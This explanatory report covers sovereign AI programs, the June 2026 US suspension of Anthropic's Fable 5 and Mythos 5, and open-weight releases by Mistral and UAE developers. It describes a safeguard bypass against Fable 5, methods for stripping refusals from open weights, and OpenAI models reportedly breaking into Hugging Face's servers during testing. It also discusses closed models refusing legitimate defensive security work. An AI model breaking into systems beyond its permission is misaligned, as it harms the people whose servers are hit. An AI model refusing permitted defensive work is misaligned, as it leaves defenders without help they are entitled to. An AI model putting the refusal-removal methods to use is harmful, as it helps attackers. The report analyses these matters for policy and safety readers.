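# Sovereign AI Programs and National Champions That Release Open Weights

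## What sovereign AI programs are and what releasing open weights means

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the models, data and computing behind the artificial intelligence it relies on, and the law that governs them. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, and many governments would rather not depend on either country. France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each backed domestic developers with money, computing or political support. A national champion is a developer, private or public, that a government backs in this way as the country's own.

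Many of these champions publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run and modify it. This is odd because a government pays for a model to gain control, and the developer then gives it to everyone, including foreign rivals and criminals. This does little harm while the models are weak. It would matter much more if a model could help with a serious cyberattack or the design of a weapon, because nobody can take back a published model.

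Models are only one part of sovereign AI programs. SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that tracks more than 130 national initiatives. Infrastructure projects, such as data centers, make up 59% of them.

### What governments want

"Sovereignty" covers several aims, and a program that serves one may not serve another. The simplest is secure access, meaning that no foreign government or company should be able to switch off a system that hospitals or ministries use. Another is control of data. South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a modern form of border control.

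Language and culture come up most often outside the English-speaking world. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contradicting the South Korean government's position. Yew and colleagues say this helped prompt Korean efforts to build models domestically. They also mention SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model whose backers advertise its proficiency in Indonesian languages.

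Another aim is to support domestic industry. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, thinks it will be extremely hard for the country's national model project to replace the world's leading models, but he wants it to serve as a catalyst for Korean AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* (2026). The last aim is defense, which ministers have recently stressed. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told reporters in June 2026 that the most capable models, used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, now determine who wins wars.

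These aims call for different purchases. A data center under local law and local management can keep data in the country while running a foreign model. A country that fears only a cut-off could download a Chinese model and keep it. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Indian companies are considering this. Only the industrial aim, and perhaps defense, requires a domestic developer. None of the five aims strictly requires publishing the weights, because a government could store the weights it paid for in its own data centers without releasing them. Publication therefore needs another explanation, such as a small developer's need to win users.

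### The suspension of June 2026

The danger of a cut-off was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when two of the most capable models in the world were cut off.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organizations in a program called Project Glasswing could use it for defensive work. On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.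 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) identified the Commerce Department as the source of the order.

The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Techzine reported that a small group still had access to Mythos. Anthropic's older and weaker models stayed available to everyone.

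The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same ones. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American companies and federal agencies, numbering more than 100 according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

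Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an offer of access shortly before the directive and then lost it. It began testing the model about three months late, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In South Korea, the directive shut out organizations that had joined Glasswing only about ten days before, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom.

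Users probably lost little in practical terms. Herald Business noted that the Korean organizations had credentials but had not yet begun to use the model actively. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few institutions can have come to depend on it, although Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost it. The loss was shocking because it showed that Washington could cut off allies' access within an evening.

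Governments reacted to the demonstration. A European Commission spokesman said US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026). Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic to get its access back (The Next Web, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026).

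France went furthest in the first week. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI and a single chatbot for all government services. He also said the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, though the service had renewed Palantir's contract for three years the previous December (Molle, 2026, *DGSI drops Palantir for French firm, says Sébastien Lecornu*). According to the machine-translated account in *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), Lecornu said the state would adopt AI built on the technology of Mistral, the French national champion, and tied the decision to the events of "recent days".

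India's IT ministry kept asking for Mythos 5, but its secretary, S. Krishnan, said it was meanwhile testing critical code with other models that he put at 60–70% of Mythos's ability. Gupta reports that the ministry was also speeding up work on Indian models. In South Korea, Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, was still citing the June order at the end of August as a reason to keep developing AI at home. He also wanted a review of whether the national model project could narrow the gap with the leaders, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

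These programs predate the June directive. The Korean and Indian model projects were already running, and the European Commission had published its own package on technological sovereignty on June 3, nine days before the directive (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The directive gave the programs' defenders a real case to point to, though it may not remain the only one. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

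Krishnan's figure also shows the limit of the insurance. A country that loses access to the best foreign model and falls back on its own gets a weaker one, which may not be good enough to find flaws before an attacker does.

### From a closed model to a fully open one

A foreign user with a copy of Fable 5 on a local server would have been technically able to ignore the directive. Whether users can have such a copy depends on how much of the model the developer publishes.

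The developer of a closed model publishes only an interface. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the replies. Users can build products with the interface, but the developer can record or refuse requests, raise the price, change the model or end the service.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else secret. Users can run it on machines they choose, which lets them keep every request on site. They can train it further on material such as Marathi court records or Swiss German dialect, and keep using the same version for as long as it suits them. Hardware limits who can run the larger models. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters (individual weights), which take up about a terabyte at one byte each, so running it requires a powerful server.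 A license may also forbid certain uses, but it restrains only people who choose to follow it.

Freedom from the provider's rules can be very useful. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails made them refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the incident.

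A user cannot tell from a model's weights which books, websites or private records the developer trained it on, and cannot use the weights to rebuild the model from scratch. For that, the developer has to release a fully open model, which includes the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. Outsiders can then search the data for copyrighted or personal material, look for the origin of a bias, or repeat the training with changes, provided they can pay for the computing. People often call both kinds of release "open source", but most open-weight models are not fully open.

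Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that holding a model's weights is enough to give a government secure access on its own terms, since no vendor can withdraw the model. This seems right. Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with the frontier, but this does not fit the results from October, when Mistral Large 4 scored 41% on a test of coding agents and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Holding the weights also secures access only to the version already downloaded. A country that depends on someone else's next release, or on American chips to run the current one, still has a supplier that can refuse to provide them.

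### Why nobody can undo a release

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, but it is also a risk, because access stays open to everyone, whatever their intentions.

The June episode shows what a closed developer can do when something goes wrong. Anthropic was monitoring use of Fable 5 and kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It withdrew the model within hours of the directive. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often. Anthropic then restored the model, and the fix reached every user at once.

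A developer that has published weights can do almost none of this. It can delete the files from its own page, but copies remain on other sites and private disks, and it does not see what people do with them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also modify the model, including by undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer keeps control only over the service it runs on its own computers, which a person with bad intentions has no reason to use.

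Closed models are still not safe. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that works against all of a model's safeguards, and says perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer. Thieves can also steal weights. But a closed developer can correct its mistakes after release, whereas no one can prevent misuse of an open-weight model at its source once the weights are published.

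### Who decides, and by what plan

It matters who decides whether to release a model's weights. Mistral is a private company with state support. It answers to investors and customers, and can keep a model closed if that is more profitable. The startups and conglomerates that the Korean and Indian governments support are in much the same position. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, is a state research institute, so the government could order it to withhold a release. Switzerland's Apertus is a public university project run by the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing center. Researchers there publish because that is their job, and they are reluctant to withhold results.

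A frontier safety framework is a published plan in which a developer names severe risks, sets capability thresholds, and says what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons design, that calls for extra safeguards. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such plans, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Only some national champions have a framework. A closed developer can rely on monitoring, account bans and better filters after launch, but these measures do very little once a model's weights are public. For an open-weight developer, it is more useful to check whether the developer tests the model as a hostile user could alter it, with its refusals trained away, and whether the framework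 includes any test result that would stop the developer from releasing the weights.

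## France: Mistral and the release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral AI is France's national champion. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. It is a private company funded mostly with private money, and it has not always published its best models. In October 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model it markets for cybersecurity, while warning that the model might help attackers.

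### From open weights to closed flagships and back

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. With 7 billion parameters, it was small enough to run on one good graphics card. Its standard Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The release was an inexpensive way to advertise a startup that had no customers.

Mistral's release policy changed once it had a product to sell. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was closed. According to DAIR.AI's summary page *Mistral Large*, Mistral ranked the model second to GPT-4 among those available through an API. The same day, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which offered the model on its cloud and invested €15 million.

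Large 2 followed in July 2024 as a compromise. Mistral published its 123 billion parameters under a research license, but companies had to buy a separate license for commercial use. In May 2025 Mistral kept another strong model, Medium 3, closed.

Large 3 returned Mistral's flagship line to a permissive license. Mistral (2025) released the 675-billion-parameter model on December 2, 2025, and the Mistral model card lists its license as Apache 2.0, the same as for the 7B model. Medium 3.5 also has public weights, under a modified version of the permissive MIT license, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card*. Competition probably explains much of the return to more open licensing. Chinese companies were by then giving away models at least as good as Mistral's, and few customers will accept a restrictive license for a weaker product.

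So Mistral has opened, closed and reopened its best models within three years, each time for business reasons. It could close the next one.

### What the French state contributes

Private investors and lenders supply most of Mistral's money, and the French state holds a small stake through Bpifrance, its public investment bank. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, and Mistral borrowed a further $830 million in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* (2025), a guide since updated. Bpifrance and several American venture capital firms were among the investors who supplied the remaining €400 million of the 2025 round. Bpifrance had also joined Mistral's first round, which raised €105 million in June 2023.

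Mistral used some public computing power at the start. When it released its 7B model, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer partly funded by the European Union, for their resources. It trained Large 4 in its own data centers.

The government is also a customer. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that gives the armed services and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The prime minister's June 2026 plans to adopt AI built on Mistral's technology would extend government use to the civil ministries. President Emmanuel Macron has also promoted the company, telling television viewers in February 2025 to download its chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT.

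France's most valuable help may have been diplomatic. In 2023, as the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to impose legal duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Mensch argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, campaigned against the draft. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first.

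They got part of what they wanted in the December 2023 agreement, which kept binding duties for general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for the most capable ones and excused open-source models below that level from some of the paperwork. Macron still complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. Less than three months after the agreement, Mistral released the closed Mistral Large and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament protested that talk of an independent European champion had served Microsoft's interests.

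None of these ties obviously lets the French government stop Mistral from publishing a model. As a small shareholder and large customer, the government can ask for a delay, but holding back a release would reverse its approach in 2023, when it used its influence to loosen the rules on Mistral.

### Large 4, from preview to public weights

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026. Users could send requests to the model but could not yet download it. Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month and said it would spend the time until then on red-teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses. The testers were "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities", who had the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

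Testing a version that rarely refuses is a sensible way to evaluate a model before publishing its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so this version shows testers roughly what an attacker would have. Testing the ordinary version would mostly measure how readily the model refuses.

The testing is a weaker check than it sounds because Mistral announced the release before the testers had done their work. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) already gave the date as October 27. A company can cancel a date it has announced, but it then has to explain itself to the customers and press who are waiting.

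Mistral also spent the same three weeks training the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives feedback and comes to favor the approaches that work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%, so testers who had only the preview were probing a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received.

Mistral's account of the testing was mostly about the product. According to *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, work with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes because early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks. Mistral described these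 testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders cannot tell which authorities took part or whether any advised against release.

Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face on October 29, two days later than first planned. Press accounts differ somewhat on the caveat that came with them. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, writes that the developers had noticed the model could potentially help with real attacks, although it refused the attempts on live targets that they saw while monitoring requests. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that Mistral had observed some actual misuse in live traffic. Both say the company was still adjusting the guardrails.

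Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, points out that people who run the weights themselves get the improved guardrails only if they install a new version. A correction could have reached all users only during the preview, which lasted 23 days.

### Size, hardware and license

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with many specialized blocks, called experts, of which it uses only a few at a time. According to Maier, it selects 4 of 128 experts for each token (a word or piece of a word) and adds one that is always on. The parameters in use at one moment, called active parameters, determine most of the cost of running the model. Mistral put their number at 49 billion in October, but 52 billion appears in the model's name on Hugging Face and in several news reports. Cornelißen explains that the larger figure includes the layers that turn text into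 numbers at the start and numbers back into text at the end.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, compared with 3,000 chips of an older generation for Large 3. Franzen puts the training time at roughly two months. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that the cluster is in France and draws 10 megawatts, which he called a fraction of what competitors use. The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. The model accepts text and images but outputs only text.

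Running Mistral Large 4 takes eight Nvidia B300 chips, or four for a compressed version. That is more hardware than a hobbyist would have at home, but a company, a well-funded university, or a criminal group that rents a server by the hour could run the model.

The model has another modified MIT license. Anyone may use, alter, further train and redistribute the model, for profit or not, but companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Cornelißen notes that it is unclear whether this exception covers products that let customers write prompts with few restrictions, since the license does not define when a customer has "meaningful control" over the input.

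These terms are stricter than Large 3's Apache license and slightly limit the model's value for sovereignty. A German or Polish cloud company cannot offer Large 4 to its government as a hosted service unless Mistral agrees, but a ministry that runs the model itself needs no permission. The restriction protects Mistral's hosting business and does not address misuse.

### How good the model is

Large 4 is well behind the leaders in general ability. At the end of October, it scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The Chinese open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32, and the closed models Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and 58. According to Maier, Mistral acknowledges the gap in its model card, where it describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model from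 the West but places it behind the leading Chinese ones.

Large 4 does better at coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, it scored 19.7%, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. In blind comparisons published by Mistral, human graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases and to Claude Opus 5.5's in 22%. Any lead among open models may be brief. When Cornelißen wrote, the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release an open model that scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Large 4 led with 41%.

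France has therefore obtained a model that it can keep whatever Washington decides, and that is clearly weaker than the ones Washington can withhold.

### What the cybersecurity tests measure

Mistral made its strongest claims about cybersecurity. They rest on several tests, which measure rather different things.

CyberGym-E2E tests whether a model can find a memory-safety bug in real open-source C and C++ programs, reproduce it to prove it is real, and write a patch. Memory-safety bugs are mistakes in handling the computer's memory that an intruder can often exploit. The preview of Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching a real vulnerability, evidently this one, and Mistral called that the highest score of any model. According to Stanciuc, the released version scored 79% and tied for first among the open models shown with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

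Mistral itself notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on this test because they refuse to do it. Both are far better at programming than Large 4, so Large 4's first-place score of 82% reflects what Mistral allows as well as what the model can do. GLM-5.3 scored 29% while its Flash version scored 74%, a gap that skill alone is unlikely to explain.

Cybench consists of 40 exercises from security competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Large 4 solved 93%, or about 37 of them. Of the tests, this one focuses most on attack, since it requires models to break into systems but not to repair them. Each exercise has a known solution, whereas a real network has defenders and dead ends, and may have no way in. Solutions to competition exercises also tend to circulate online, where developers collect training data.

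The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index combines tests of whether a model can find flaws in a codebase, reproduce them, and patch them without breaking the program. The index includes CyberGym-E2E. Large 4 scored 51%. Stock told Nolan that the model was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding", but the chart in Mistral's own announcement shows two Chinese open models ahead of it on this index.

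| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Refusal of harmful cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 57% | 76% | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 56% | 79% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 51% | 79% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | China | 50% | 74% | – |
| Kimi K3 | China | 41% | – | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 36% | 29% | 87% |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 34% | – | – |

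*Scores as Mistral published them in October 2026, rounded. A dash means no reported score.*

Large 4 is, however, the best open model for this work from outside China, by a wide margin over Beam 1.0. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that tests by Artificial Analysis support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but expose gaps in programming. It also reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense wants to test the model in depth.

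Large 4 probably added little to what attackers already had, because they could download Chinese models with similar or better scores in the table. This defense of the release works only for a developer that is behind. If Mistral catches up with the frontier, as it says it intends to, it will be releasing capabilities that nobody else has made freely available.

None of the tests measures a complete attack on a defended organization. After finding and reproducing a flaw, an intruder must still turn it into reliable access, move through the network and avoid detection.

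### Why the refusal rate says little

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. The requests come from the cyber-related parts of JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which are public test sets. The first two check whether a model will answer harmful questions, including questions disguised to get past its training. AgentHarm checks whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that require several steps and tools.

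A figure like this is informative for a closed model, because every user gets the same refusals, but when the weights are public, it applies only to people who use the model unmodified.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove that behavior with the same kind of training. A user continues training the model on examples of a model complying with harmful requests until it complies too. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, though a model of this size still requires a powerful server. A user can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it without further training. Because the license allows altered copies to circulate, only one person has to remove the refusals for others to use the result. Maier observes that none of Mistral's refusal figures measures what happens after such a change.

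Better training may not stop even the unaltered model from helping some attackers. Mistral says the model refuses malicious requests and does legitimate defensive work without needless refusals. But reproducing a vulnerability is the same task whether the person asking wants to repair the program or break into it, and an attacker can present the target's code as his own and ask for a security review. The test sets mostly contain obviously malicious requests, so a model can refuse nearly all of them and still help attackers who lie about their purpose.

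The testers with reduced moderation were well placed to produce a more useful figure, the model's score on offensive tasks when it refuses few of them.

Earlier Mistral models also had trouble refusing harmful requests. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) compared two Mistral models that read both images and text, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Anthropic's Claude models. It found the Pixtral models 60 times more likely to produce material on child sexual exploitation and 40 times more likely to produce information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with the child-protection organization Thorn, and would examine the results.

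Enkrypt AI sells AI security products, so it gains when a well-known model looks unsafe, and such ratios become very large when the comparison models almost never fail. Still, the gap was too wide for marketing alone to explain. The Pixtral models are old now, and the 2026 figures suggest that Mistral has since put much more work into refusals, at least for cyber requests, though refusals are the least important part of safety for open-weight models.

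### The argument that refusals hurt defenders

Mistral argues for publishing a model with these abilities on the grounds that closed models fail defenders. Defending a program often begins with proving that a flaw is real, and closed models may refuse to help because the request resembles an attack, while attackers find ways around the refusals. On this view, the safeguards mainly burden honest users, who do not try to trick the model. Mistral adds that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk. Lample told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that a company cannot be left worrying that "the model you are using to protect yourself might disappear one day".

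The complaint is partly a sales pitch, but evidence supports it. The best closed models score near zero on CyberGym-E2E because they refuse a task that defenders perform. Hugging Face ran into the same obstacle during the July break-in. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security researchers at Cisco Talos, also argues that increasingly restrictive models slow incident response. After the suspension of June 2026, foreign customers also have to treat a withdrawal as a real possibility.

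Some defenders have started to use Large 4. Stanciuc reports that customers run it for automated penetration testing, in which AI agents probe a company's own applications for ways in and write up what they find. In Mistral's announcement, the American contractor Booz Allen says the model matched other leading cyber models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code, at an attractive cost. A testimonial in a launch post is weak evidence, though this one comes from people who do security work.

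Mistral is also preparing a variant of Large 4 with fewer safeguards for penetration testing and for imitating an adversary's behavior. This variant is not part of the open release. Antipov reports that only vetted corporate partners will get it, and that they may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have agreed. Closed developers can also give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

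That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If refusals mostly hinder honest users, Mistral has little reason to withhold the less restricted version from the public. But if that version is dangerous enough to require vetting, it matters that a skilled user can modify the public weights to get something similar. The variant may have additional training that nobody could easily reproduce, in which case withholding it does some good. Mistral's phrase "expanded cyber capabilities" suggests such training but doesn't confirm it.

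Vetted access cannot guarantee that defenders won't be cut off. This is the strongest part of Mistral's argument, but it only justifies letting defenders hold a copy of the weights. Mistral could have licensed the weights to hospitals, banks and ministries and kept them off Hugging Face, though it would have given up the developers and publicity that a public release brings. Whether open cyber models help defenders more than attackers overall is a separate question, and the answer depends on how fast each side can use them.

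### What Mistral discloses and withholds

Mistral publishes weights but says very little about how it made them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about their data, computing, testing and policies. Mistral scored 18 in the 2025 edition, down from 55 in 2024, although the questions had changed and scores fell across the industry. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero on describing how it acquires training data. It cites Mistral's help pages, where the company writes, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and says it keeps some of the code and resources behind its open models proprietary.

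When the index's first edition appeared in 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds fully open models, objected that many of its questions suit companies that sell hosted services. A developer that publishes weights cannot easily count its users or report how they behave, and loses points for it. The researchers also complained that the index gives too little credit for openness that lets outsiders examine a model themselves. These objections are a fair defense of some low scores and help Mistral a little, but they do not excuse missing information about training data, which an open-weight developer can describe as easily as any other. The *Mistral Large 3* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which is compiled by people who value open release, likewise records public weights and no information on the data for either pretraining or fine-tuning.

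Mistral's secrecy about what went into Large 4 weakens its sales argument. Stock suggested to Nolan that someone could adjust a Chinese model to leak a company's secrets, and Mistral advertises the "clear lineage" of Large 4 as a reason to trust it. But customers who download Large 4 cannot check this and have to take Mistral's word, much as DeepSeek's customers have to take DeepSeek's. There is a real legal difference, since Mistral answers to European courts, but it does not depend on Mistral publishing the weights.

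Mistral documented little about the model's risks at launch. It released Large 4 with a model card, a short description of the model and how to run it. A detailed technical report was still to come on October 30, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish a system card with a major model, a longer document that reports tests for dangerous abilities and misbehavior. No system card for Large 4 appears in accounts of the release through early November. The only safety evidence in those accounts is the refusal rate and the caveat about misuse.

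Mistral agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. In October 2026 it said publicly that Large 4 might help with real attacks, but it had not published a test result showing how much. The weights will have been available to anyone for weeks before outsiders can read a technical report on the model.

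## United Arab Emirates: Falcon, K2 and G42

The United Arab Emirates has published model weights since 2023, and its government owns or steers every developer involved. The most capable of these models, K2 Horizon, came out in September 2026. Unlike Mistral, its developers released the training data and code along with the weights. They also published safety test results, some of them poor, but the tests did not cover whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

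### Three developers under one government

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university. In May 2025 the university set up the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI (2026).

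G42 builds data centers, runs a cloud business and sells AI services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, owns a stake, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. G42 has helped launch K2 models, but IFM develops them.

Most of the money for the models is public. The Abu Dhabi government funds both TII and the university, and in February 2024 the research council promised $300 million for a foundation to support Falcon as an open-source project. Neither institute needs income from its models, so neither has Mistral's reason to keep its best ones closed. But the government could order either institute to withhold a model.

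### From Falcon 180B to Falcon-Emirati

TII released Falcon 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, in May 2023. Its first license required companies that earned more than $1 million from the model to pay a 10% royalty. TII soon replaced it with the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

Falcon 180B followed in September 2023 and was one of the largest and strongest open-weight models of its day. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The license was stricter than before. Companies could use the model commercially for free but needed TII's permission to offer it as a shared hosted service, much as Mistral now requires for Large 4.

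TII's later models were much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 ranged from 0.5 to 34 billion. TII released Falcon-H1 under its own license, which is based on Apache 2.0 but adds an acceptable use policy.

Each layer of Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space model side by side and combines their results. Attention, which most language models rely on, compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It is good at retrieving an exact detail from far back, but the model has to keep a record of every earlier token, so long documents take a lot of memory. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Each update takes little memory and computation however long the text is, but the summary can lose details. In Falcon-H1, a fairly small amount of attention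 recovers exact details and the state-space part does much of the remaining processing, which suits reading long documents on modest hardware.

In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. In October it announced Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. The state news agency WAM (2026), in a story carried by the newspaper Al Bayan, reports that TII adapted it from Falcon-H1 Arabic using Emirati writing, standard Arabic texts about local culture, and synthetic data. The model scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry in the dialect, higher than every other open model in the comparison. WAM mentions access through TII's Falcon Chat service but not downloadable weights.

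TII's move to small regional models lowers the risk that it will release something dangerous, mainly because it has stopped competing to build the most capable open model. Falcon 180B was one of the most capable models anyone could download in 2023, so its release could in principle have given attackers new capabilities. Falcon-Emirati is better at Emirati idiom, which is of little use to attackers. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack would choose one of the much stronger Chinese models.

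Regional models have risks of their own. With Falcon-Emirati, TII announced a 1.6-billion-parameter speech recognizer that transcribes Emirati speech and, in TII's tests, beat a 30-billion-parameter model. WAM lists subtitles, meeting notes and customer service among its uses. Cheap, accurate transcription of a dialect would also help anyone who wanted to monitor phone calls in bulk. Safety frameworks concerned with weapons and cyberattacks would not cover this use.

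### K2 Think and its Chinese base

MBZUAI and G42 launched the first K2 Think in September 2025 as an Emirati reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. The developers built it by further training Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on reasoning tasks. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the training data overlapped with the tests used to score it.

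K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, fixed the first problem and addressed the other. It has 70 billion parameters and is built on K2-V2, a base model that IFM trained itself. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* calls it the first K2 Think to be open "from end-to-end", from the original training data to the evaluations. The announcement carried by AAP under the same title adds that IFM curated all the training data and removed material that overlapped with the tests.

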